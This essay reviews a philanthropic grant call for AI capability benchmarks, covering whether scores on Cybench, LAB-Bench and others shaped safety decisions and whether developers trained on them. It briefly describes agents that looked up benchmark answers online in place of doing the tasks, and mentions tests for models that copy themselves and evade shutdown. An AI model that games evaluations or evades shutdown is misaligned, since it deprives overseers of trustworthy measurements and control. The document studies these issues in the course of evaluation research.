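Anthropic used Cybench for longer, listing it among its cyber tests in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It ran the benchmark again on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but judged that it was no longer informative enough. In the summary of a later system card, for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic highlights newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. OpenAI reported GPT-5.3-Codex's score on CVE-Bench, another benchmark from the call.

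Governments or leading developers are known to have used at least three of the funded benchmarks: Cybench, LAB-Bench and CVE-Bench. The groups that built them received about $6.9 million, a little over a quarter of the $25 million. Most academic benchmarks never appear in a safety report, so this is a respectable result. It is less clear how much the call contributed to it. LAB-Bench appeared four months after the recorded date of FutureHouse's grant, and Cybench only one month after Stanford's, so both might have existed without the money.

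### Decisions about safeguards

In 2023, Cotra imagined precautions that would tighten once a model reached a given ability. For a hacking benchmark to trigger such precautions, a company or government needs a rule connecting ability to safeguards. According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, Anthropic's safety policy had no formal thresholds for cyber risk when the company released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on Cybench, but no rule required Anthropic to respond to that score.

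Two months later, Anthropic did restrict a model because of its hacking ability. Only vetted partners could use Mythos Preview, with priority for companies and open-source projects that would use it to secure their systems. Cybench could not have been the reason, because the publicly available Opus 4.6 already had a perfect score on it. Anthropic said it had come to rely less on fixed benchmarks and more on realistic work, such as finding unknown flaws in actual software.

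Saturation also confused outsiders. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks people first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview was much better at turning flaws into working attacks, but those scores didn't show it. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy commentator quoted at length in Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, had already complained that some cyber tests were "literally useless".

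OpenAI came closer to acting on a benchmark. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 had scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 76% in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and began planning as though every new model might reach the "High" level in its safety policy. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* defines "High" as the ability to develop working attacks that exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites.

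Here, rising scores on hacking contests seem to have influenced how a developer prepared for its next models. Open Philanthropy had wanted that kind of early warning, but the exercise has no known connection to its grants. In the next warning, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its coming Astra model. It based this on different evidence, namely internal evaluations and the judgment of experts.

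Benchmarks were harder to use in judging whether a model could automate AI research. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for this ability, and the company decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed it, mainly because in its own use the model did not seem close to replacing senior researchers. In a survey, technical staff thought the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress. It admitted that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for its decision, because the model did very well on any task defined clearly enough to use as a formal test.

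The available tests were too easy to settle the question, and outsiders had to trust the staff of the company that would benefit from the answer.

No company in these published decisions named a score on a funded benchmark as its reason for adding or removing a safeguard. Such a case may still exist, since companies explain few of their decisions in detail. Low scores may also have persuaded a developer in 2024 that it could put off expensive precautions, without leaving a record.

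### The successor call and the dispute over Cybench

By early 2025, Open Philanthropy had its own doubts about the existing tests. In a successor to the 2023 call, it offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million and sought tasks that would challenge world-class experts and take them days or longer. In 2023, it had asked for at least one task that would take a typical professional a few hours.

Coefficient Giving also narrowed the subject to abilities that could contribute to a global catastrophe, such as automating AI research, undermining human oversight, or carrying out a complete cyberattack. Tests of ordinary office work no longer qualified unless the applicant could show that the skill was necessary for a catastrophe. Coefficient Giving wanted strong scores to be convincing evidence that a model could do serious harm, whereas most existing tests could only reassure people when a model failed.

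Open Philanthropy described shortcomings in two benchmarks it had funded. It gave LAB-Bench as an example of a benchmark at or near saturation because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached human level on two of its five sets. This overstates the case, since the model was well behind experts on the other three, but it reached human level on those two within about four months of the benchmark's publication. The funder also wrote that Cybench measured a precursor of catastrophic hacking ability and did not directly test whether an agent could find the most valuable unknown flaws. The same page still recommends Cybench as an example of a challenging benchmark.

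A commenter named Søren, replying to Open Philanthropy's forum announcement, *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, called AI companies' safety policies "safety-washing" and wrote that "no decision-relevant conclusions" could be drawn from tests like Cybench and RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of AI research. Søren thought people could respond appropriately without knowing more about what current models could do.

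The announcement's author replied that both benchmarks were useful but imperfect proxies for abilities central to serious threats. The author said that companies and others were using the results as inputs to safety policies and proposals for governing AI, and that the results provided some evidence about the chance of a catastrophe, though they would not determine exactly what anyone should do. The author agreed that the tests would have to become harder and more robust before anyone could rely on them. On safety-washing, the author did not consider AI companies the main audience, and did not think voluntary policies should determine how companies release models in the long term.

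Søren's claim is too strong. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model can break into well-defended systems. Suppose also that every model with that ability would solve all of Cybench, and so would half of the models without it. If the new model solves every task, the chance that it has the ability rises from 20% to 33%. If it solves only a fifth of them, the chance falls to zero, and the official might reasonably decide not to demand expensive protections.

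In practice an agent may fail because of a poor scaffold, as the Stanford results for o1-preview suggest, so the chance would not quite fall to zero. Low scores in 2024 were still useful evidence. Søren's objection became stronger as models improved. If every new model, harmless or not, solves all the tasks, a perfect score leaves the official's estimate at 20%. The announcement included no example of a decision that Cybench had changed, and a benchmark can be an input to a policy without affecting what the policy requires.

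### Sceptics and worried experts

The best evidence on whether test results could bring the two sides together still predates the call. It comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 AI Adversarial Collaboration. Its most useful question was whether testers would find an agent that could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown, but even the answer to that was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. None of the known grants from the call paid for a test of all three abilities.

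Such a finding would probably not sway Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic and one of the call's recipients. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, published in April 2025, he and Cotra discussed what evidence would change their minds. Narayanan thought people should assume, partly as a precaution, that every model can escape and reproduce itself, and should build defences that do not depend on this being difficult. Someone who already assumes this would learn little from a test confirming it.

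Narayanan mainly argued that the outside world limits the speed of AI progress, because agents have to learn much of what they need inside real organisations, where mistakes can have serious consequences and people are reluctant to be experimented on. He expected large economic effects to arrive gradually, over decades. Cotra feared that AI companies would concentrate on using AI to improve AI, so the rest of the world would see little change until very capable systems arrived within a few years.

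Cotra suggested several observations, and Narayanan agreed that they would count against his view. An agent that could reliably do the shopping or plan a wedding would be "super convincing", even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. A general assistant that worked well enough for him to want to use it would be "a big shift". If Cotra could see inside AI companies and found that they let AI systems lead teams and move large sums of money, that would be "really strong evidence that would substantially change my views". These observations all concern reliability or actual use, whereas the benchmarks from the call mostly measure whether an agent can complete a task at all. For example, the US institute counted a Cybench task as solved if one attempt in ten succeeded.

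On hacking, he wanted to know whether AI was helping attackers more than defenders. Cybench cannot show this because it tests only attack. He preferred something like the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA that ended in 2016, in which automated systems attacked and defended software against each other. BountyBench, which the Stanford group released the same year as the interview, came closer to this by measuring how well agents find, exploit and repair the same flaws. But its agents do not compete, and a repair on a test machine is weak evidence of how quickly a real company would install it.

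Narayanan also raised a problem for Suleyman's million-dollar test. He was not convinced that the ability to run a successful company made sense as a fixed skill, because success depends on having an advantage over competitors, and an AI system that everyone has gives nobody an advantage. Cotra accepted that such abilities are relative. An agent that made $1 million in 2025 might make much less in 2030 without having become any worse, because its rivals would be using AI too.

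The conversation brought them closer on policy. Both wanted companies to reveal more about how they use AI internally, and Narayanan preferred this to restricting openly available models. He could imagine supporting some kind of pause if a randomised trial found that AI could talk high-school students through making smallpox, provided that a pause would keep that ability from attackers. But neither mentioned a result from a benchmark the call had funded, and they still disagreed about how much warning the world would get.

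### Forecasts instead of scores

Cotra later told 80,000 Hours about a panel of ten investors, technologists and safety researchers who were asked whether AI would be able to do everything humans can do by 2030. About seven thought this more likely than not. Eight then predicted that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade, so at least five must have held both views. When Cotra pressed some of them, they fell back on a much weaker idea of what AI would be able to do. People can apparently agree with the same statement about what AI will be able to do and still expect completely different consequences.

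She thought each side also had a ready explanation for the other's mistakes. People who expect slow change point out that earlier generations always expected a revolution too, and those who expect fast change think the others cite vague bottlenecks whatever the evidence. A benchmark score does not count as evidence against either explanation. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, described forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth ranging from an extra 0.3 percentage points a year to growth of more than 1,000%.

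Cotra was more hopeful about the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs with money from the companion call. The institute repeatedly asks 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and superforecasters what will happen over the next six months, one year and five years. Topics include benchmark scores, whether companies will report hiring fewer people because of AI, and whether an AI system will be able to plan an event in the real world. Participants explain how their answers relate to their longer-term views, and the institute can later check who was right.

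This design could show whether the two sides are converging, which a benchmark cannot do by itself. It would not show that a benchmark caused the convergence, because forecasters also use AI products and read the news. In *Studying and Forecasting the Real-World Impacts of Systems Built from LLMs*, Open Philanthropy was especially interested in forecasts of real-world effects conditional on a benchmark score, which would help more. If sceptics said in advance that a score of 90% would double their estimate of job losses, but kept the same estimate when agents reached 90%, the benchmark would clearly have failed to persuade them.

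### Cotra's later view of benchmarks

By the time of the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra regarded benchmarks as the easiest evidence to collect and the least informative. She was still pleased with some of the grants, especially Cybench. But she thought benchmarks consistently overestimate AI's real-world performance, because their tasks are cleaner and more self-contained than real work. She did not expect benchmarks alone to make anyone sound an alarm.

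A 2025 METR trial supports her point about real work. Experienced software developers were slower when they could use AI, even though models were scoring well on programming benchmarks at the time. Mogensen and Stockton note in *Beyond benchmarks* that a later METR trial suggests AI made developers faster, though problems with its method make the result uncertain. Cotra had not expected the slowdown to last and wanted many more such trials, including some run by AI companies on their own staff.

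Cotra still wanted companies to publish scores, but on a fixed schedule. She suggested that each company publish its highest internal score every three months. Companies usually report scores when they release a model, so a company could keep a much stronger model for internal use without outsiders knowing. She also wanted to know what share of changes to a company's software had been both mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI systems, since this would show how far people had handed over control.

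Cotra thought an effective alarm would have to involve society as a whole, as the response to COVID did, and doubted that a small government office could raise one by itself. She said it would be very powerful if someone as sceptical as Narayanan looked at the data and announced that the danger was real. For that purpose, she was now most interested in trials, surveys of how companies use AI, and expert forecasts. Researchers could have proposed all of these under the companion call in 2023, but it attracted far less interest than the benchmark call. Cotra thought this was because it is hard to come up with good ways to measure AI without benchmarks.

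## Whether the benchmarks became targets for developers

Most researchers funded through the call who have published a benchmark released nearly all of their work. Several also wrote that they hoped developers would use their benchmarks to build better agents.

### What the recipients released, and why

The ethics statement for Cybench, Stanford's collection of hacking puzzles, contains the most careful reasoning. Zhang and colleagues released the tasks, their agent and a solution script for each task, although other researchers, including a later co-author of CVE-Bench, had withheld the details of similar hacking agents.

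Zhang and colleagues considered the risks that criminals might use the agent against real systems and that "releasing the framework may accelerate development of stronger cybersecurity agents", which is Cotra's worry about acceleration applied to hacking. They still thought release was right. They reasoned that one more agent and benchmark would add little risk, because security professionals already use open tools that automatically attack systems to find weak points, and other groups had published similar work. They also argued that governments needed evidence before regulating AI and that other scientists can't check secret work.

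These reasons address the worry about criminals better than the worry about acceleration. Zhang and colleagues cited an argument that restrictions mainly hurt people who obey the law, because criminals can get equivalent tools on the black market. But an AI company that wanted to train on Cybench would not buy it there, so withholding the tasks would have slowed the company at least a little. Zhang and colleagues also counted encouraging automated hacking tools as both a risk and a benefit, since defenders can use them too.

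The argument that one more release adds little risk is also weak because each release makes the next one look more harmless, even though many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. When the Stanford group repeated the argument in 2025 for its release of BountyBench, the earlier published work included Cybench. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the group's claim that Cybench was the first open benchmark with professional-level puzzles.

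In BountyBench's much shorter ethics statement, Zhang and colleagues refer to these reasons but discuss only misuse directly. They add that BountyBench also tests repairs, which favour defenders, and that they hope to speed up repair research. They published all their code and their experiment logs.

Except for those who built hacking benchmarks, the recipients mostly saw faster progress on agents as a reason to publish. Siegel and colleagues hoped that CORE-Bench, which Open Philanthropy may not have funded, would "spur the development of future research agents". They wrote software that runs the whole benchmark in a little over two hours instead of more than 20 days, and released it so that developers could easily test their own agents. Xu and colleagues released the entire simulated firm used in TheAgentCompany and described their results as a baseline for developing both models and agents.

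*LABBench2*, the successor to FutureHouse's biology benchmark LAB-Bench, lists what developers should work on: finding sources, extracting facts from PDFs, using scientific databases and handling DNA sequences. Nearly all its authors are affiliated with Edison Scientific, which shares senior researchers with FutureHouse. FutureHouse wants to automate research, so its researchers have reason to want developers to aim at the benchmark.

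LAB-Bench is the clearest case of a recipient withholding questions, since FutureHouse kept a fifth of them private. Siegel and colleagues set aside 45 of their 90 papers for testing and used the other 45 while developing their agent. This kept them from misjudging their own agent, but anyone else could still get the test papers because all 90 came from a public website.

### Scores published with new models

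A company might only quote its score on a benchmark when it launches a model. A researcher might go further and adjust an agent's prompts and tools until it does well, without changing the model. The call's critics had most reason to fear that developers would train models on the tasks, or on close copies, because a model keeps the new ability wherever it is used.

Companies have published scores on the funded benchmarks, but the known examples come from safety documents rather than advertising. Anthropic used Cybench in its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. *LABBench2* cites very high scores on parts of LAB-Bench from OpenAI's system card for o1 and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI also rewrote LAB-Bench's questions about faulty laboratory protocols so that models had to answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list.

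A high score on a test of hacking or laboratory biology suggests that a company's product is capable but also dangerous, and may lead to demands for expensive precautions, so the company has mixed motives when it reports one. A high score on a test of fixing software bugs has no such drawback. A Cybench score in a system card is therefore only weak evidence that Anthropic was trying to raise that score. It does show that Anthropic had the tasks running on its own computers, which is most of what it would need to train on them.

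### Agents adjusted to a benchmark

The best-documented case of tuning comes from CORE-Bench's own creators, who roughly tripled AutoGPT's score on the hardest tasks in a few days. They gave the agent hints and added a check that it had saved its answers in the right format. They based the changes on its failures on the 45 development papers, but its scores also improved on the other 45. On the easiest tasks from those other papers, its score rose from 36% to 60% with GPT-4o and from 9% to 44% with GPT-4o mini.

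Some of the improvement is of little use outside the benchmark, since saving answers under the right headings does not make an agent much better at science. A newer model running in Claude Code, a general programming agent, eventually solved the benchmark, which tuning had failed to do.

The developers of OWL-RolePlay, an agent that Xu and colleagues tested on TheAgentCompany, seem to have tuned it to a different benchmark, GAIA. The version tested came from a code branch called "gaia58.18", apparently named after its GAIA score. GAIA was published too early to have been funded through the call. With GPT-4o, OWL completed 4.0% of the tasks in TheAgentCompany, while the general agent OpenHands completed 8.6% with the same model. OWL divides a job among several agents. Its browsing agent often ran out of steps, and when the main agent sent it back to try again, it often failed to pick up where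 it had left off.

That is only one comparison, but it suggests that some of the gains from tuning an agent to a benchmark don't carry over beyond that benchmark. If so, the scores are less informative than Open Philanthropy hoped, though such tuning is also less dangerous than critics feared.

### Training on similar tasks

The strongest evidence of training involves people connected with the grants. *SWE-smith* (2025) describes a method for producing large amounts of training data for software engineering agents. It acknowledges funding from Open Philanthropy and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and discussions and support from Karthik Narasimhan, among others. Open Philanthropy had funded a software engineering benchmark by Narasimhan's group through the call.

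The acknowledgements don't identify the grant, so the money may not have come from the call. If it did, it helped pay for work that the call was meant to exclude, since training data is used to build better agents. If it didn't, Open Philanthropy was still supporting the improvement of agents while telling applicants to the call that it would not.

Training on SWE-smith data works. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) lists a fairly small open model trained with it at 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of SWE-bench tasks that people have confirmed can be solved. In the same paper, models trained on SWE-smith did slightly worse than models trained on SWE-Gym, a training collection that Graham Neubig co-authored, although SWE-smith has far more tasks. The paper concludes that realistic data is more effective than larger amounts of artificial data.

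Realism was central to construct validity, the first of the call's three Cs. If realistic tasks also make the best training data, then Open Philanthropy's main criterion made the benchmarks more useful to developers. However, most of the funded benchmarks are small. A model trained at length on Cybench's 40 tasks would probably learn those tasks more than the general skill, so a developer would have to use them as patterns for making many more.

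In biology, the link between a funded benchmark and training is closer. *LABBench2* cites a December 2024 paper, *Aviary: Training language agents on challenging scientific tasks*, as an example of near-perfect or superhuman results on parts of LAB-Bench. Jon Laurent, Andrew White and Samuel Rodriques, who had also created LAB-Bench, co-wrote the paper within about five months of publishing the benchmark. The citation alone does not establish whether the agents trained on LAB-Bench questions or only on similar ones.

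*LABBench2* is better suited to training than LAB-Bench was. For the questions about DNA and protein sequences, biologists wrote 20 templates and produced 20 versions of each. In some questions, the model must design primers, the short pieces of DNA that start a common laboratory reaction. Many designs can be correct, so a program simulates the reaction with the model's primers and checks the result. FutureHouse's researchers chose this method to make the scoring fair, but a program that accepts any correct answer is also useful for training. A developer could write thousands more questions from the same templates and mark them all automatically, as reinforcement learning requires.

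There is less evidence about the hacking benchmarks. AI companies rarely disclose which tasks they train on, so outsiders can't tell whether any company trained its models on Cybench, CVE-Bench or BountyBench.

### Why a rising score is not enough

Scores on the funded benchmarks rose quickly, but they would have risen quickly even if developers had ignored the benchmarks, because models were improving at almost everything. Claude models reached 100% on Cybench as they also became much better at finding flaws in real software. Practice on contest puzzles could have contributed to both gains, but so could general improvement.

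The way people run a benchmark also changes. The best score on TheAgentCompany rose from 24.0% to 30.3%, but Xu and colleagues used version 0.14.2 of OpenHands for the first figure and version 0.28.1 for the second, so some of the increase may come from the scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, whose authors include three of the call's recipients (Percy Liang, Arvind Narayanan and Daniel Kang), reports that earlier researchers had run only two of the study's nine agent benchmarks with the same scaffold on at least four of the models it covers. Some providers also replace the model behind a name without notice. In most of the study's comparisons, setting a model to reason for longer made it less accurate.

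Agents can also raise a score by cheating. Some agents in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share data, and looked up the answer instead of doing the task. Test data had leaked into one scaffold for a customer-service benchmark, so the researchers had to discard its results after paying for the runs.

Models may memorise tasks without anyone intending it. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier set of hacking puzzles from a student competition run at New York University. Claude 3 beat the median human score in the 2022 finals but scored no points in the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. The 2023 puzzles may have been harder, but a drop to zero looks a lot like memorisation. But this is not evidence that Anthropic targeted the competition, because contestants often publish their solutions and training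 data drawn from much of the web will include them.

The first results on the funded hacking benchmarks do not appear to depend much on solutions the models saw in training. On Cybench, nearly all successful runs were on puzzles released after the model's training data ended, except for those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had newer training data. On BountyBench, about four-fifths of the value of what agents found came from flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. These checks do not cover later models.

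### What developers would have used anyway

In the 2024 discussion of the grants, Owen guessed that developers would aim at other benchmarks of similar quality if these did not exist. This is more plausible for some subjects than for others.

Benchmarks most plausibly became targets in software engineering, where developers were already competing on SWE-bench. A new grant could hardly have made the field much more of a target than it already was. Siegel and colleagues noted in September 2024 that language models alone solved less than 5% of SWE-bench, while agents solved more than 30%. A month later, *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024) introduced 619 tasks involving images, from 17 JavaScript projects, partly to encourage agents that "do not overfit to SWE-bench". The best existing system solved 12.2% of them. The images and the change of programming language made these tasks harder, so the low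 score does not prove overfitting, but people were clearly worried about it.

Earlier hacking benchmarks were easier than Cybench. The puzzles in one public set took its creators an average of 3.5 minutes each to solve. OpenAI and the UK's AI Safety Institute had private collections that included professional-level puzzles, so OpenAI had little need of Cybench for its own development. Academics and smaller companies without such a collection had more to gain from it.

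Xu and colleagues compared TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work, with 18 earlier benchmarks and environments. By their count, five of these covered a range of real work, and WebArena already hosted realistic websites for agents. None of the 18 broke long tasks into separately scored checkpoints. These checkpoints were TheAgentCompany's main addition and the feature that would most help someone improve an agent.

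LAB-Bench had the fewest predecessors. *LABBench2* describes it as among the first broad tests of practical biology research, at a time when most science benchmarks resembled textbook questions. But FutureHouse was building research agents and needed to measure them, so it would probably have written a similar test anyway. Without the grant, it might have kept more of that test private.

The leading companies could also have built their own versions cheaply. TheAgentCompany took 20 people about two months, or roughly 3,000 hours of work, which would cost $300,000 at $100 an hour. Zhang and colleagues report that verifying each CVE-Bench task took 5 to 24 hours, or 200 to 960 hours for all 40 tasks. These are small amounts for companies that spend billions of dollars on AI, so the public benchmarks can't have saved them much.

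Besides saving money, a public benchmark can speed up progress by letting companies compete on its scores. They cannot compete on private tests, because nobody outside can compare the results. If famous benchmarks helped make agents good at programming, as Xu and colleagues suspected, a famous benchmark of office work could have drawn developers towards office work.

There is little sign that TheAgentCompany became a target for developers. When Xu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, it still did worse at administration and finance than at software engineering. But they ran this test only months after publishing the benchmark, so results for newer models would be more informative. Overall, the funded benchmarks probably added very little to the leading companies' progress in software, somewhat more to what smaller groups could do in hacking, and perhaps most in biology.

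### Ways to publish results without providing a target

Keeping some benchmarks private came up in Open Philanthropy's webinar. A milder option is to make models harder to compare. Evaluators could publish only the best performance on each task, as a commenter proposed to ARC Evals in 2023, or only the number of agents that completed it, as ARC Evals did.

Publishing only the best result on each task can work when the testers control the tasks. It would do little for Cybench or TheAgentCompany, because any company can download them, calculate its own score and advertise it. It also hides less when one model is well ahead. When the US AI Safety Institute ran Cybench in 2024, o1 solved every task that any other model solved. A list of the best results would have matched o1's own results, and OpenAI could have recognised them by running the same tests.

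Another option is to put a unique string of characters in every task file. Developers can then remove those files from their training data, and outsiders can test whether a model reproduces the string. But this relies on developers to remove the files, and it fails if someone copies or rewrites a task without the string. OpenAI's reworded protocol questions, for example, might not have included it.

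Researchers can also keep adding new tasks. Zhang and colleagues designed Cybench to grow over time, and Siegel and colleagues noted that they could update CORE-Bench from the website that supplied its papers. But adding tasks can take a lot of work, up to tens of hours for each new system or task in BountyBench. The Stanford group wants to automate this work and points out that agents already do something similar when they write an attack or a repair during the test. Automation would keep BountyBench supplied with new tasks, but it would also let developers produce realistic training tasks in large numbers.

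As a simpler precaution, researchers could publish the scores and the logs of failed attempts, but give the logs of successful attacks only to people who want to check the results. Developers can train a model to imitate another model's successful attempts, so a public log of a successful attack can serve as training data as well as a scientific record. Restricting these logs would sacrifice some of the openness that Zhang and colleagues valued, but much less than withholding the benchmark would.

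### Evidence that would settle the question

One informative comparison is between public tasks and private tasks of the same kind. Suppose a company's models improve from 30% to 70% on the public tasks and from 30% to 60% on the private ones. General progress should affect both sets equally, so about 10 of the 40 points probably come from exposure to the public tasks:

effect of exposure = (rise on public tasks) − (rise on private tasks)

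Small benchmarks make this difficult. Siegel and colleagues' tuned agent solved about 26% of the hardest tasks from the papers they had used for development and 21.5% of those from the other papers. With 45 papers in each group, that difference is only about two tasks, so it is weak evidence of tuning. The table shows roughly how large a gap must be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, assuming scores near 50% and the usual 95% confidence level.

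| Benchmark | Tasks developers can see | Tasks set aside | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench | about 1,920 | about 480 | 5 points |
| CORE-Bench | 45 | 45 | 21 points |
| Cybench, if a fifth of it had been private | 32 | 8 | 39 points |

LAB-Bench is the only one of these three large enough to reveal a modest effect. If FutureHouse published each new model's score on both the public and the private questions, anyone could see whether developers were training on the public ones.

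This would not detect training on close copies, which should raise both scores. Detecting that requires a test of the same ability in a different form. Comparing overall scores on LAB-Bench and *LABBench2* would not work, because the researchers deliberately made the newer questions harder.

A fairer comparison is possible within *LABBench2*. It has 168 questions that require finding and reading a research paper. Some are reworded from LAB-Bench, but most are new, and all need a written answer. If recent models do much better on the reworded questions than on the new ones, and models from before LAB-Bench's release in July 2024 do not, the recent models have probably learned from the originals.

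Neither comparison would show whether a company had deliberately aimed at a benchmark. The company could answer that by listing the benchmarks whose tasks it had trained on or used as patterns for new tasks, and letting an outside auditor check the list. A company might reasonably object that this would give away part of its training method. It could instead give the list only to the auditor, who would publish whether each benchmark in the company's safety reports was on it.
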